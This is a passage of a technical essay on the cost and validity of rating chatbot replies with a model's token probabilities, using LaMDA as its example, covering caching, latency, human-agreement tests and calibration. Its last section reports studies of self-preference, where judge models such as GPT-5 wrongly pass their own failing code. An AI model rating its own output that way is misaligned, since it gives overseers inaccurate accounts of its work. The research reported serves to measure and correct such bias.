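Writing the candidates also takes about $2.7\times10^{14}$ FLOP. Self-rating adds 13 percent to that, while a classifier of the same size doubles it. The small classifier adds less than 1 percent.

These figures leave out the attention calculation, which would add about 0.4 percent for LaMDA at this length. Two tokens per rating is a slight overestimate, because the program can read the probability of "1" as soon as the model has processed the criterion's name. If the name is a single token, one token is enough.

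The classifier's figures assume that it reads the conversation only once and has an output for each criterion. A separate judge can also use a cache to avoid reprocessing the same text. *ASAP* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt starts with a long fixed text and ends with the candidate, so only the ending needs processing each time. Without a cache, the classifier would read the conversation 16 times, or 4,000 tokens in total. At 1 billion parameters, it would still need less than a quarter of the arithmetic of self-rating.

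Under the original assumptions, the two methods require the same computation when the classifier has $137\times128/1{,}000\approx17.5$ billion parameters. A longer conversation makes self-rating relatively more efficient, and at 10,000 tokens that size falls to about 1.6 billion. More criteria have the opposite effect, because each one adds 32 tokens to self-rating and almost nothing to a classifier that has already read the text. With 32 criteria, self-rating would process 1,024 tokens, slightly more than the classifier.

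### Changing the model or the text

A different model can't normally use the generator's cache, because its weights produce different keys and values. This applies even to a copy of the generator that has been trained further as a judge. Some researchers are working on ways to share caches between such variants, according to *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), but a developer using an ordinary server should expect the copy to process all 1,000 tokens.

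The same model also cannot reuse its cache for a reply if the text before the reply changes. Developers often start a judge's prompt with instructions such as "You are a strict evaluator", followed by the conversation. Every key and value after those instructions may then differ from the stored ones. Ordinary prefix caching reuses only the opening text that two prompts share. In the tests in *KV-Repurpose* (2026), prefix caching could not reuse a document's cache after the instructions before the document changed.

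Self-diagnosis also has this problem, because its prompt puts a quotation mark before the text. If LaMDA had to reread everything under new instructions, it would process at least 1,128 tokens, more than a separate classifier of the same size would.

With a chat model, a program can reuse the cache by asking for the rating in the next turn of the conversation. This may not work with models that reason before they reply, since some chat services remove the reasoning from earlier turns. The reply then follows different text, so the server has to process the reply again. *Context Language Models* (2026) proposes moving the stored keys and values of the remaining text to avoid this reprocessing.

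Reusing a cache after the text has changed only approximates full recomputation, and it is uncertain whether the approximation is good enough for ratings. *KV-Repurpose* found average performance comparable to full recomputation on 25 long-document tasks. But *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* found that reuse methods that worked for generating text could change a judge's decision when it compared several candidates. The two results are compatible because individual verdicts can change even if average performance stays about the same.

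Some of the saving can disappear even if the text matches exactly. Serving programs often store the cache in blocks, and the widely used vLLM has a default block size of 16 tokens (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026, *PrefixBench-H100*). In the worked example, the conversation and one reply fill 15 blocks, with 10 tokens left over. If the program sends each rating as a separate request and the server reuses only full blocks, the model has to process those 10 tokens again each time. The total rises from 128 tokens to 768, and the saving over a same-sized classifier falls from 87 percent to 23 percent. SGLang avoids this by storing tokens individually.

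### Keeping the cache long enough

For every token, LaMDA's cache holds a key and a value from each of 128 attention heads in each of 64 layers. At 128 numbers per vector and 2 bytes per number, that is about 4.2 MB per token, or 4.2 GB for the worked example. This is small next to the 274 GB of weights, but 100 such conversations at once would need 420 GB, so servers have to delete old entries.

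A rating request usually follows the reply almost immediately, so the cache is probably still there. *TraceLab* (2026) measured cache use by coding agents, which are models that write code and run tools. The cache supplied 97.5 percent of the input tokens when a tool's result prompted the next step, and 84.4 percent when the agent had to wait for a person.

Even a request sent quickly can't reuse the cache if it goes to a machine that doesn't have a copy. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) studied a commercial service that ran many models and found that most requests reused either nearly all of their input or almost none. Under heavy load, the service spread one user's requests over several machines, each of which needed its own copy of the cache. In the worst case, none of the 64 ratings in the worked example would reuse the cache, and the model would process $64\times252=16{,}128$ tokens, about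 16 times as many as the separate classifier.

LaMDA had not generated its training dialogue, so it had no cache from generation to reuse when rating it. It had to process each turn first, but the ratings on all four criteria could share that computation.

### Writing a chain of thought

If LaMDA wrote 100 tokens of reasoning before each rating, it would process about 6,500 tokens in total, more than six times as many as the same-sized classifier. It would also take longer per token, because a model can process existing text in parallel but has to write new tokens one at a time, as Shewale and colleagues explain.

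In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate that having a model check its own solutions under a separate prompt doubles the computation for each answer. Their alternative produces a score with at most one extra token.

The recent paper *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared three judges that write out their verdicts with two models that return only probabilities, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. The judges that wrote text cost 16 to 357 times as much and took 5 to 350 times as long. Jev judged all nine test sets in 29 seconds for about 6 cents, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 6,298 seconds and cost 66 times as much.

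These ratios can't isolate the cost of writing, because the models and their providers' prices also differ. The Decider has 27 billion parameters, so small size alone doesn't explain its low price. Comparing one model with and without written output would be more informative. In *An Alternative LLM-as-a-Judge Local Pipeline for Better Stability and Batch Scaling*, Ralev (2026) describes such a change, from structured text to comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and claims lower latency but gives no figures.

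### Scoring the generator's hidden states

A separate rater can also reuse the generator's computation. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, trained a rater called SWIFT on the hidden states that a model produces as it generates a response. For each token, a linear layer computes a reward and a weight, and the response's score is the weighted average of the rewards.

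The SWIFT version for Llama-3.1-8B has about 270,000 parameters, whereas the reward models it is compared with have 6.7 to 13 billion. SWIFT would need about $4\times10^8$ FLOP for the 800 reply tokens in the worked example, while self-rating would need about $2\times10^{12}$ to process 128 rating tokens with the 8-billion-parameter model. Since SWIFT has its own weights, a rater doesn't have to share the generator's output weights to save computation. The main requirement is to reuse the generator's intermediate results.

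Like a linear probe, SWIFT needs access to the hidden states and labelled examples. Guo and colleagues used 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight answers to each, and labelled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference solution.

### The effect on waiting time

Users don't always notice a large reduction in arithmetic. Shewale and colleagues measured the time until a model produced its first token, with and without a cached opening text. They ran Qwen2-7B on one Nvidia H100 chip with two serving programs, sending one request at a time. These are median times in milliseconds.

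| Length of shared opening | vLLM, no reuse | vLLM, reuse | TensorRT-LLM, no reuse | TensorRT-LLM, reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 25.2 | 23.7 | 23.9 |
| 2,048 tokens | 92.1 | 37.2 | 90.5 | 48.4 |
| 8,192 tokens | 345.1 | 53.0 | 306.1 | 58.2 |

With 8,192 shared tokens, the cache made the first token arrive 5 to 6.5 times as fast. In the worked example, the conversation and one reply total only 250 tokens. If the time saved is roughly proportional to length, it would be less than 10 milliseconds per request on this model, though a larger model would save more.

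Queueing can easily cancel out the time saved by caching. When Shewale and colleagues sent 32 requests at once with a shared opening of 4,096 tokens, the median wait rose from 42 to 759 milliseconds with vLLM and from 52 to 319 with TensorRT-LLM, although the share of input that came from the cache hardly changed. A program that sends 64 ratings as separate requests could therefore lose more time in the queue than it saves through the cache, so it is better to process them together.

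The evidence on small models is mixed. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) found that prefix caching sped up reasoning models with at least 14 billion parameters but slowed down 7-billion-parameter ones. Shewale and colleagues found no slowdown on their 7-billion-parameter model, even when requests had no shared opening. The two studies used different models and test requests, so developers should measure the effect on their own system.

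Self-rating also doesn't remove the largest delay in a system like LaMDA. The program can't choose a reply until the candidates are complete, whichever model rates them.

### Memory during reinforcement learning

Developers also use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they train a model to write responses that score well. *OPPO* (2025) lists four models in the common version, which is based on the PPO algorithm: the model being trained, a reward model that scores its responses, a frozen reference copy used to limit how far training changes that model, and a value model that estimates the expected reward.

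*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the memory for all four at 40 bytes per parameter, or 280 GB if each has 7 billion parameters. The reward model takes only 2 of the 40 bytes because its weights don't change during this stage. Removing it would save 14 GB, or 5 percent. The value model's weights do change, so it takes 18 bytes per parameter, and removing it would save 126 GB.

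The saving is larger if the reward model is larger than the other models, and *HetRL* (2025) notes that it can be. At the same 2 bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter reward model would take up 140 GB.

The saving in arithmetic is also modest. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter for each token a model reads and 6 for each token it learns from. One PPO step in its experiments took 16 FLOP per parameter per token, excluding the generation of responses. A reward model of the same size would add 2 more for reading the responses, increasing that total by an eighth.

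In principle, the reference model could provide the ratings with little extra computation. *HetRL* describes how the reference model already processes every prompt and response to compute their probabilities, so a program could add a rating prompt at the end. This would keep the rater fixed while the model writing the responses changed, and would avoid adding a fifth set of weights (or a fourth, if the reward model is removed).

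### Training and labels

Fine-tuning the largest LaMDA model took 36 hours on 64 chips, while pre-training took 57.7 days on 1,024 chips. Fine-tuning therefore used about 2,300 chip-hours, or 0.16 percent of the 1.4 million used for pre-training. The model also learned to write better replies and use a search tool during those 36 hours, so learning to rate responses took only part of that time.

Self-rating didn't necessarily save Google 1.4 million chip-hours, because a separate classifier would normally also start from a pre-trained model and need only its own fine-tuning. Training a small classifier might take less computation than training the large model to produce ratings. Fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter LaMDA for all of its tasks took 3 hours on 16 chips, or 48 chip-hours. Computing the loss only on the rating saves little training computation, because the network still has to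 process the conversation and the reply before it can predict the rating.

LaMDA's design did not reduce the human labelling needed, because a separate classifier could have learned from the same labels. That labelling took at least 450,000 assessments of replies. Prompting a model that has no training on the criterion avoids this work, but a separate judge can be prompted in the same way.

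## Checking the scores against human judgements

Even when a model rates responses without labelled training data, researchers still need human ratings to check whether people agree with its token scores. A few hundred ratings can be enough, so this takes much less work than labelling LaMDA's training data did.

### Designing the test

A sound test has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of responses from the kind of conversation the system will handle. If the scores will choose among candidate replies, include several candidates for each prompt.
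2. Have at least three people rate every response on each criterion, without seeing the model's scores.
3. Measure how far these people agree with one another.
4. Set part of the sample aside, and use only that part to choose the rating prompt, the scale and the formula.
5. Score the remaining responses with those choices fixed, and compare the scores with the human ratings.

Separate data for choosing a prompt matter because results can vary so much between prompts. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered a described loss, such as damage to a GPS device under a policy for car "accessories". They worded the question nine ways and compared the probabilities of the answer tokens with the answers of about 30 people for each of 138 claims. The correlation between Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's scores and the share of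 people who considered the loss covered was 0.72 with a plain yes-or-no question and about −0.4 with another wording. GPT-4 gave the same verdict under all nine wordings for only 5 of the 138 claims.

A developer who tries nine wordings and reports the best result will usually overstate the agreement with human judgements, because the best wording won partly by happening to suit those responses. The developer can avoid this by testing the chosen wording on new responses.

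The sample also has to be large enough. If the correlation is 0.5 in a sample of 100 responses, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. With 400 responses, it narrows to between 0.42 and 0.57.

### The human ceiling

People disagree about quality, so even an ideal score can't match their ratings perfectly. The human ceiling is the highest agreement a score could reach given that disagreement. If the ratings of any two people have a correlation of $\rho$, and the test averages the ratings of $m$ people whose errors are independent, the ceiling is

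$$\sqrt{\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}}$$

With three raters and $\rho=0.3$, the ceiling on the correlation is 0.75, so a score with a correlation of 0.70 would be close to the best possible. If $\rho$ were 0.9, the ceiling would be 0.98, and the same 0.70 would be mediocre.

A single person's ratings are also a useful comparison. Under the same assumptions, with $\rho=0.3$, they would have a correlation of only 0.41 with the average of three other people's ratings. A model that reached 0.50 would agree with that average better than a typical rater does, but would still be far below the ceiling.

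*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports that ratings by OpenAI's GPT-5 correlated more strongly with the group's average than those of 29 of the 36 human participants did. GPT-5's ratings were about as good as the average of two randomly chosen people's ratings. Adding more people to the average raised the correlation substantially, but averaging several model judges helped only modestly, perhaps because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

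### Calibration

Scores are calibrated if they match the frequencies of human verdicts. Correlations and pairwise accuracy don't measure calibration. In this invented example, a model has scored five equal-sized groups of replies.

| Model's score for "safe" | Share that people judge safe |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.85 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 80% |
| 0.99 | 95% |

The scores put the groups in the same order as the human shares, so the Spearman correlation between them is 1. But the scores are 0.31 too high on average. If a developer accepts every reply that scores at least 0.90, people will judge 22 percent of the accepted replies unsafe, although the scores imply about 5 percent.

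Calibration isn't enough either. On LaMDA's safety data, where 86 percent of the labels were "safe", a model that gave every reply a score of 0.86 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the unsafe ones.

The insurance experiment shows that a model can rank claims usefully even when the cut-off is badly placed. Under the plain question, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave "covered" the higher probability for 59 claims, while the majority of people chose "covered" for 84. Purushothama and colleagues then used the human answers to find a better cut-off. They counted a claim as covered if the probability of "covered" was no more than 0.28 below that of "not covered". With this change, the model agreed with the majority on 79 percent of the claims. GPT-4 needed a similar shift and reached 83 percent. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority on 61 percent.

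### Easy and hard prompts in one correlation

A correlation across many prompts can be high even if the model can't tell good replies to the same prompt from bad ones. Suppose that people and a model rate three replies to an easy prompt and three to a hard one, as follows:

| Prompt | Human ratings of the three replies | Model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, 8, 7 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Hard | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

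The correlation across all six replies is 0.86 because the model gives higher scores to replies to the easy prompt, which are better. Within each prompt, the correlation is −1, so a program that used these scores to choose a reply would pick the worst one for both prompts.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a milder version in real data. GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted from both. The response it rated highest was the best one 31.6 percent of the time, not much better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Choosing by rating achieved 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that always choosing the best response would have achieved.

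The overall correlation is the sum of a part from differences between prompts and a part from differences within them:

$$r=r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_sB_h}+r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{W_sW_h}$$

$B$ is the share of the variance that lies between prompts and $W$ is the share within them, for the model's scores ($s$) and the reference scores ($h$). Only 26 percent of the variance in GPT-5's ratings and 19 percent in the reference scores lay within prompts, so the second part is $0.27\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}\approx0.06$. The other 0.41 came from agreement about which prompts had better responses.

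Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier evaluation pipeline and does not establish that people produced them. The comparison of 0.47 with 0.27 is still a good illustration of the effect pooling can have, but neither figure measures agreement with people.

Pooling also affects how much we can learn from the largest test of token scores, *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*. In it, Thelwall and Yang had GPT-4o-mini rate 96,800 journal articles from one to four stars, using only titles and abstracts. UK universities had submitted the articles to a national assessment, in which experts rated each one. But the organisers destroyed the individual ratings, so Thelwall and Yang compared each article's score with its department's average rating.

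The expected score, averaged over five requests, was slightly better overall than the standard method of letting the model discuss an article before rating it. It had the highest correlation of the five methods tested in 24 of 34 fields, which contained 98 percent of the articles. It came first in only three of the ten arts and humanities fields.

A departmental average can weaken the correlation, because it ignores the differences between a department's articles. It can also make the model look more accurate than it is. If GPT-4o-mini had learned to recognise the kind of research strong departments do, its scores would correlate with departmental averages even if it couldn't tell a department's best article from its worst. The results are therefore good evidence about which scoring method works better on this task, but weaker evidence about how accurate an individual article's score is.

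Thelwall and Yang also asked the model to write out the percentage chance of each rating. This worked much worse, and more than half of the answers were the same list of 10, 20, 40 and 30 percent. But in Landesberg's study, asking GPT-5 for the probability that one response was better than another gave an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. The studies used different models and questions, and the first measured ranking while the second measured calibration, so neither method is the safe choice for every purpose.

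### What a majority label leaves out

Many tests compare a model with majority labels, which hide disagreement just as they did in LaMDA's training data. This can make a poor judge look better than a person. In the earlier example, each of five people has a 70 percent chance of calling a reply sensible, so the majority does so about 84 percent of the time. If this holds for every reply, a program that always answers "sensible" will match 84 percent of the labels. Another person from the same group would match only 63 percent, because they would say "not sensible" three times in ten and usually be in the minority when they did.

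A token score of 0.70 would describe these replies exactly, but the majority label loses this detail by turning 0.70 into "yes" before the comparison. It is better to compare the yes-probability with the *share* of people who said yes, as Purushothama and colleagues did with their insurance claims. This requires more than a handful of raters per item, because the share among three people can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent.

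### Consistent ratings can be inaccurate

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small models that people can run on their own computers, as raters. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters wrote three answers to each of 100 questions. Nine people rated the 300 answers from 0 to 100, and the two models rated every answer three times with the same written rubric.

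| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 0.145 to 0.405 | 0.178 to 0.491 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average rating minus human average, in points | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| All three ratings identical | 97.3% | 92.3% |

LLaMA was the more consistent judge and the less accurate one. Consistency is easy to achieve, since a model that gave every answer 70 points would never contradict itself. This matters for token scores in particular. Reading the probabilities avoids the randomness of sampling, so a token score will look very consistent whether or not people agree with it. (It may still vary a little when a company hosts the model. Thelwall and Yang sent the same request five times and got probabilities for three stars of between 82 and 92 percent.)

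Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the low correlations. Their ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, which puts the human ceiling at 0.998. This agreement is remarkably high for ratings on a 100-point scale, and the paper doesn't identify the raters.

Answer length also explained little of the correlation between the models' scores and the human ratings. The answers averaged only 130 characters, and people rated longer ones slightly higher. Controlling for length changed LLaMA's correlation from 0.275 to 0.265 and Qwen's from 0.340 to 0.364.

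The type of question made a bigger difference, as these correlations with the human average show:

| Question type | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.592 | 0.678 |
| Instruction following | 0.462 | 0.154 |
| Mathematics | 0.026 | 0.506 |
| Reasoning | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| Writing | 0.156 | 0.132 |

Each row covers only 60 answers, so a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.25. Each answer got a single overall rating, so the rows are types of question rather than criteria. Tiwari pooled answers to different questions, so the results don't measure how well the models would choose among the three answers to the same question. Both models were already old in 2026, so the results may not be typical of current large models.

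### Labels from another model

Tiwari's results also show why a benchmark labelled by another model doesn't measure agreement with people. LLaMA's ratings had a correlation of 0.531 with Qwen's, almost twice as high as with the human ratings. Using Qwen's ratings as the reference would therefore have overstated LLaMA's agreement with people.

The likely reason is that models share some of their errors. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six LLM judges with human raters and found that the judges departed from human ratings in similar ways. If one such model labelled a benchmark, those shared departures would be scored as correct. Comparing scores with a stronger model's can still help to find broken prompts or formatting errors, but only human ratings can show whether both models are wrong.

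### Can the model replace a human rater?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives developers a yes-or-no answer on whether the model is good enough to use, which a correlation does not. The procedure requires at least three human raters and 50 to 100 rated items.

The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with the others. Suppose three people rate a reply "yes", "yes" and "no", and the model rates it "yes". If the test leaves out the person who said "no", the model agrees better with the other two, who both said "yes". If it leaves out one of the people who said "yes", the result is a tie.

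For each person, the researchers calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well, $\rho^f$, and the share on which the person does at least as well, $\rho^h$. Ties count in both. The model beats that person if a statistical test supports

$$\rho^f>\rho^h-\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the lower cost of the model's ratings. After a correction for running several tests, the model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

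The size of the allowance can decide whether the model passes the test. Suppose that, on 100 items, the model is the better match on 20, the person on 12, and they tie on 68. Ties count for both, so $\rho^f=0.88$ and $\rho^h=0.80$. With no allowance, the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level ($p\approx0.08$), but with $\varepsilon=0.1$ it is ($p\approx0.001$). A developer should therefore choose the allowance before seeing the results.

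Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one of six models passed with at least one prompting technique. Each dataset had up to 24 combinations of model and prompting technique, so a developer who picks the best of them should confirm its result on new items.

For numerical ratings, the test measures the typical distance from the other people's ratings. An expected score can gain an advantage over human raters simply because it can be a fraction. If the other ratings are 3 and 4, an expected score of 3.5 is closer to them than any whole number a person could give.

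The test also requires the same people to rate all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces this requirement with repeated random draws. Each draw takes three human ratings per item, swaps one for the model's, and measures how much the agreement among the three changes. The model passes if disagreement is very unlikely to have risen by more than 10 percent. About 100 items were often enough for this test.

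Passing has a limited meaning because both tests compare the model only with the particular people who did the rating. If those people agree little with each other, almost anything can replace one of them. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They recommend using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2.

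### Results for current models

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With chain-of-thought prompts, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 35 percent. Taking each model's best prompting technique for each dataset raised this to 47 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17.

How closely the model's ratings matched human ratings depended heavily on the criterion. The first column of figures below gives the agreement among three people, and the other columns give the agreement when the model's ratings replace one person's. All the model's ratings used chain-of-thought prompts.

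| Judgement (dataset) | People only | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse in conversations (ConvAbuse) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Moral judgement (Scruples) | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Irony (EPIC) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-350) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

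On summaries and moral judgement, Gemini's ratings agreed with two people's ratings more closely than a third person's did. On persuasiveness, replacing just one of the three people's ratings with Gemini's removed most of the agreement. No model passed on the persuasiveness dataset with any prompting technique.

The safety row is the most relevant to LaMDA because it covers the 350 conversations from LaMDA's safety corpus that Aroyo and colleagues had people rate again. Human agreement is low, and both large commercial models in the table reduced it, while the much smaller Gemma raised it slightly. A model's general ability is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will match people on a contested criterion.

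*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports a judge's agreement with human raters separately for factuality and fluency, using 100 outputs from questions that take several steps to answer. The Pearson correlations were 0.884 for factuality and 0.861 for fluency, and the Spearman correlations were 0.855 and 0.753, all far higher than Tiwari's figures. But the outputs were the first 100 in the dataset instead of a random sample, and the paper relies on p-values far below 0.001 as evidence that the judge is reliable. With 100 outputs, even a correlation of 0.34 would have a p-value below 0.001, so a small p-value shows that the agreement is better than chance but not that it is good enough for the judge to be used.

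Most of these 2026 results are for ratings that the models wrote out. Ratings computed from the same models' token probabilities might agree with human judgements more or less closely, so a developer can't assume that the figures apply to them.

Trained reward models tend to beat prompted judges on benchmarks such as RewardBench, but those benchmarks test overall preference, so the lead may not extend to a named criterion. Someone who wants to find interesting replies, or replies that contain medical advice, should test both kinds of model against human ratings of that criterion. The test should compare responses to the same prompt, as RewardBench does, because pooling responses across prompts can inflate the accuracies.

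### Correcting scores with a small labelled sample

If the scores rank responses well but are badly calibrated, a few human labels can often repair them. Maia Polo and colleagues propose a method called Bridge, which assumes that people and the model respond to the same underlying quality but that the model's ratings also depend on other features, such as length. For a yes-or-no criterion with yes-probability $y$, we can write the corrected probability of a human "yes" as

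$$\sigma\left(a\log\frac{y}{1-y}+b-c\,x\right)$$

where $x$ is a feature of the response and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are numbers fitted to human labels. In the simplest version, $c$ is zero and only two numbers need fitting. If $a=0.5$ and $b=-1$, a yes-probability of 0.99 becomes 0.79, and one of 0.90 becomes 0.52.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on ratings from 1 to 5 and on choices between pairs of responses. They used token probabilities for three GPT models and repeated sampling for three others. With 20 to 320 human labels and no extra features, the corrected probabilities were more accurate and better calibrated on average than the raw ones. Logistic regression on the raw probabilities also helped, though less on the 1-to-5 ratings.

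As long as $a$ is positive, the two-number correction leaves the order of the yes-probabilities unchanged, so it can't help a program that picks the wrong reply; changing the order requires features.

Length was the clearest such feature. On both datasets, all six judges gave longer responses lower ratings than people's preferences would predict. This contradicts the common finding that model judges favour long answers. The researchers suggest that earlier results differed because they came from comparing whole systems instead of individual responses. Judges also undervalued creative and engaging responses in pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and overvalued bold text. These are associations in existing data, so another feature correlated with length could be the real cause.

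When a developer only needs an average, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that people would call sensible, there is a simpler correction. Calderon and colleagues point to several papers on it, including work by Angelopoulos and others from 2023. The basic idea is to score all $N$ replies with the model, have people rate a random sample of $n$, and add the average difference:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-f_j)$$

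Suppose a model is asked whether each of 10,000 replies is sensible, and its average probability of "yes" is 0.90. On a random sample of 200 of these replies, the model averages 0.88, but people call only 78 percent sensible. The model's average is 0.10 too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate of the share of all 10,000 that people would call sensible is $0.90-0.10=0.80$.

The correction removes the model's average bias, whatever caused it, if the sample is random. The amount of human work it saves depends on the correlation $r$ between scores and ratings. If the developer also rescales the scores to fit the sample, and $N$ is much larger than $n$, then $n$ human ratings give about the same precision as $n/(1-r^2)$ ratings without a model. With 100 ratings, that would be equivalent to 113 ratings at Qwen's correlation of 0.34 and about 440 at a correlation of 0.88.

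### Who wrote the rated text

Even if a model's scores agree with human judgements on text by people or other models, they may not agree when the model rates its own replies. The studies differ in whose text the model rated and in whether they used scores from token probabilities.

| Study | Text | Who wrote it | Token scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari | Answers to questions | GPT-2 | No |
| Landesberg | Chatbot responses | Llama models | No, in the main results |
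| *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* | Journal articles | People | Yes |
| Purushothama and colleagues | Insurance claims | People | Yes |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Chatbot responses | Many models | Yes, for the GPT judges |
| Omar and colleagues | Text, images, audio and video | People and various models | No |

The mixed collections may include a few responses written by the judge itself, but none of the main results separates self-ratings from other ratings. The most direct test of self-ratings is still the one by Kadavath and colleagues, whose largest model was well calibrated on answers from multiple-choice tests but poorly calibrated on answers it had written. A developer who plans to use self-ratings should therefore test them on the model's own responses, and include some by other models for comparison.

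## Errors when a model rates its own text

A model can overrate its own text in two ways. It may rate the text higher than equally good text by someone else, which is called self-preference. It may also miss a mistake for the same reason it made it. This second error would remain even if the model could not tell whose text it was rating.

### Measuring self-preference

Suppose a model gives its own replies an average of 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and gives other models' replies 3.9. The gap of 0.4 could be entirely correct, since its own replies might be better. People who rate the same replies give them 4.0 and 3.9. Quality therefore explains 0.1 of the gap, and the other 0.3 is self-preference:

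$$(M_{\text{own}}-M_{\text{other}})-(H_{\text{own}}-H_{\text{other}})=0.4-0.1=0.3$$

Here $M$ is the model's average rating and $H$ is the average human rating. The calculation needs all four averages. If the model had given other models' replies 4.2, it would have rated everything 0.3 too high, and the result would be zero.

An excess of 0.3 doesn't prove that the model rated the replies higher because it wrote them. The model might exaggerate every difference in quality, or favour a feature, such as bullet points, that is common in its own replies. Researchers can test the first possibility by having the model rate another author's replies that people also rate 4.0. If those get 4.3 as well, the author makes no difference. They can test the second by having other models rate the same replies. If those models also give 4.3 and 3.9, the excess comes from a bias that the models share.

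### What remains after controlling for quality

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often use a substitute. In *Beyond the Surface: Measuring Self-Preference in LLM Judgments*, Zhi-Yuan Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the majority choice of three other models, which agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs. By this standard, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own responses. It preferred them to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3 percent of the time, while the three reference models preferred them 54.5 percent of the time. Qwen would have looked biased if compared only with Llama, which preferred Qwen's responses 50.0 percent of the time.

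By the same measure, the small Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own responses 41.7 percentage points too often. A judge that picks at random will choose its own response half the time, however bad it is, so this result may not indicate extreme self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated guessing from self-preference. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was the worse of two and measured the judge's probability of choosing it. They then replaced that answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative, and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference. The middle column below is calculated from the other two.

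| Judge and task | Chooses its own worse answer | Chooses another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The smallest Qwen model was guessing. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported exceeded this baseline. Some large models still had a clear bias on factual questions, while GPT-4 rated its own summaries more harshly than others'.

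*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also provides evidence that the average effect is small. Of its ten judges, Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its ratings of its own selections and of others', but nearly every judge ranked Kimi's selections among the best. In a statistical model that allowed for such differences, self-preference was not significant on any criterion, although individual judges varied a lot.

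Results are more worrying for the format closest to LaMDA's. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models give yes-or-no verdicts on one criterion at a time. The models wrote out their verdicts, so results may differ for scores taken from token probabilities. For computer code, each criterion was a test that the code either passed or failed when run, so the right verdict was known. The researchers calculated how often a model wrongly said its own code had passed a test it failed, and divided this by the rate for code from unrelated models.

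A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Ten of the judges had ratios between 0.8 and 2.2, but OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B had 6.0 and GPT-5 had 20. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97 percent of the time, so its high ratio could reflect a rare error. For example, its ratio would be 20 if it passed 20 percent of its own failures and 1 percent of other models' failures.

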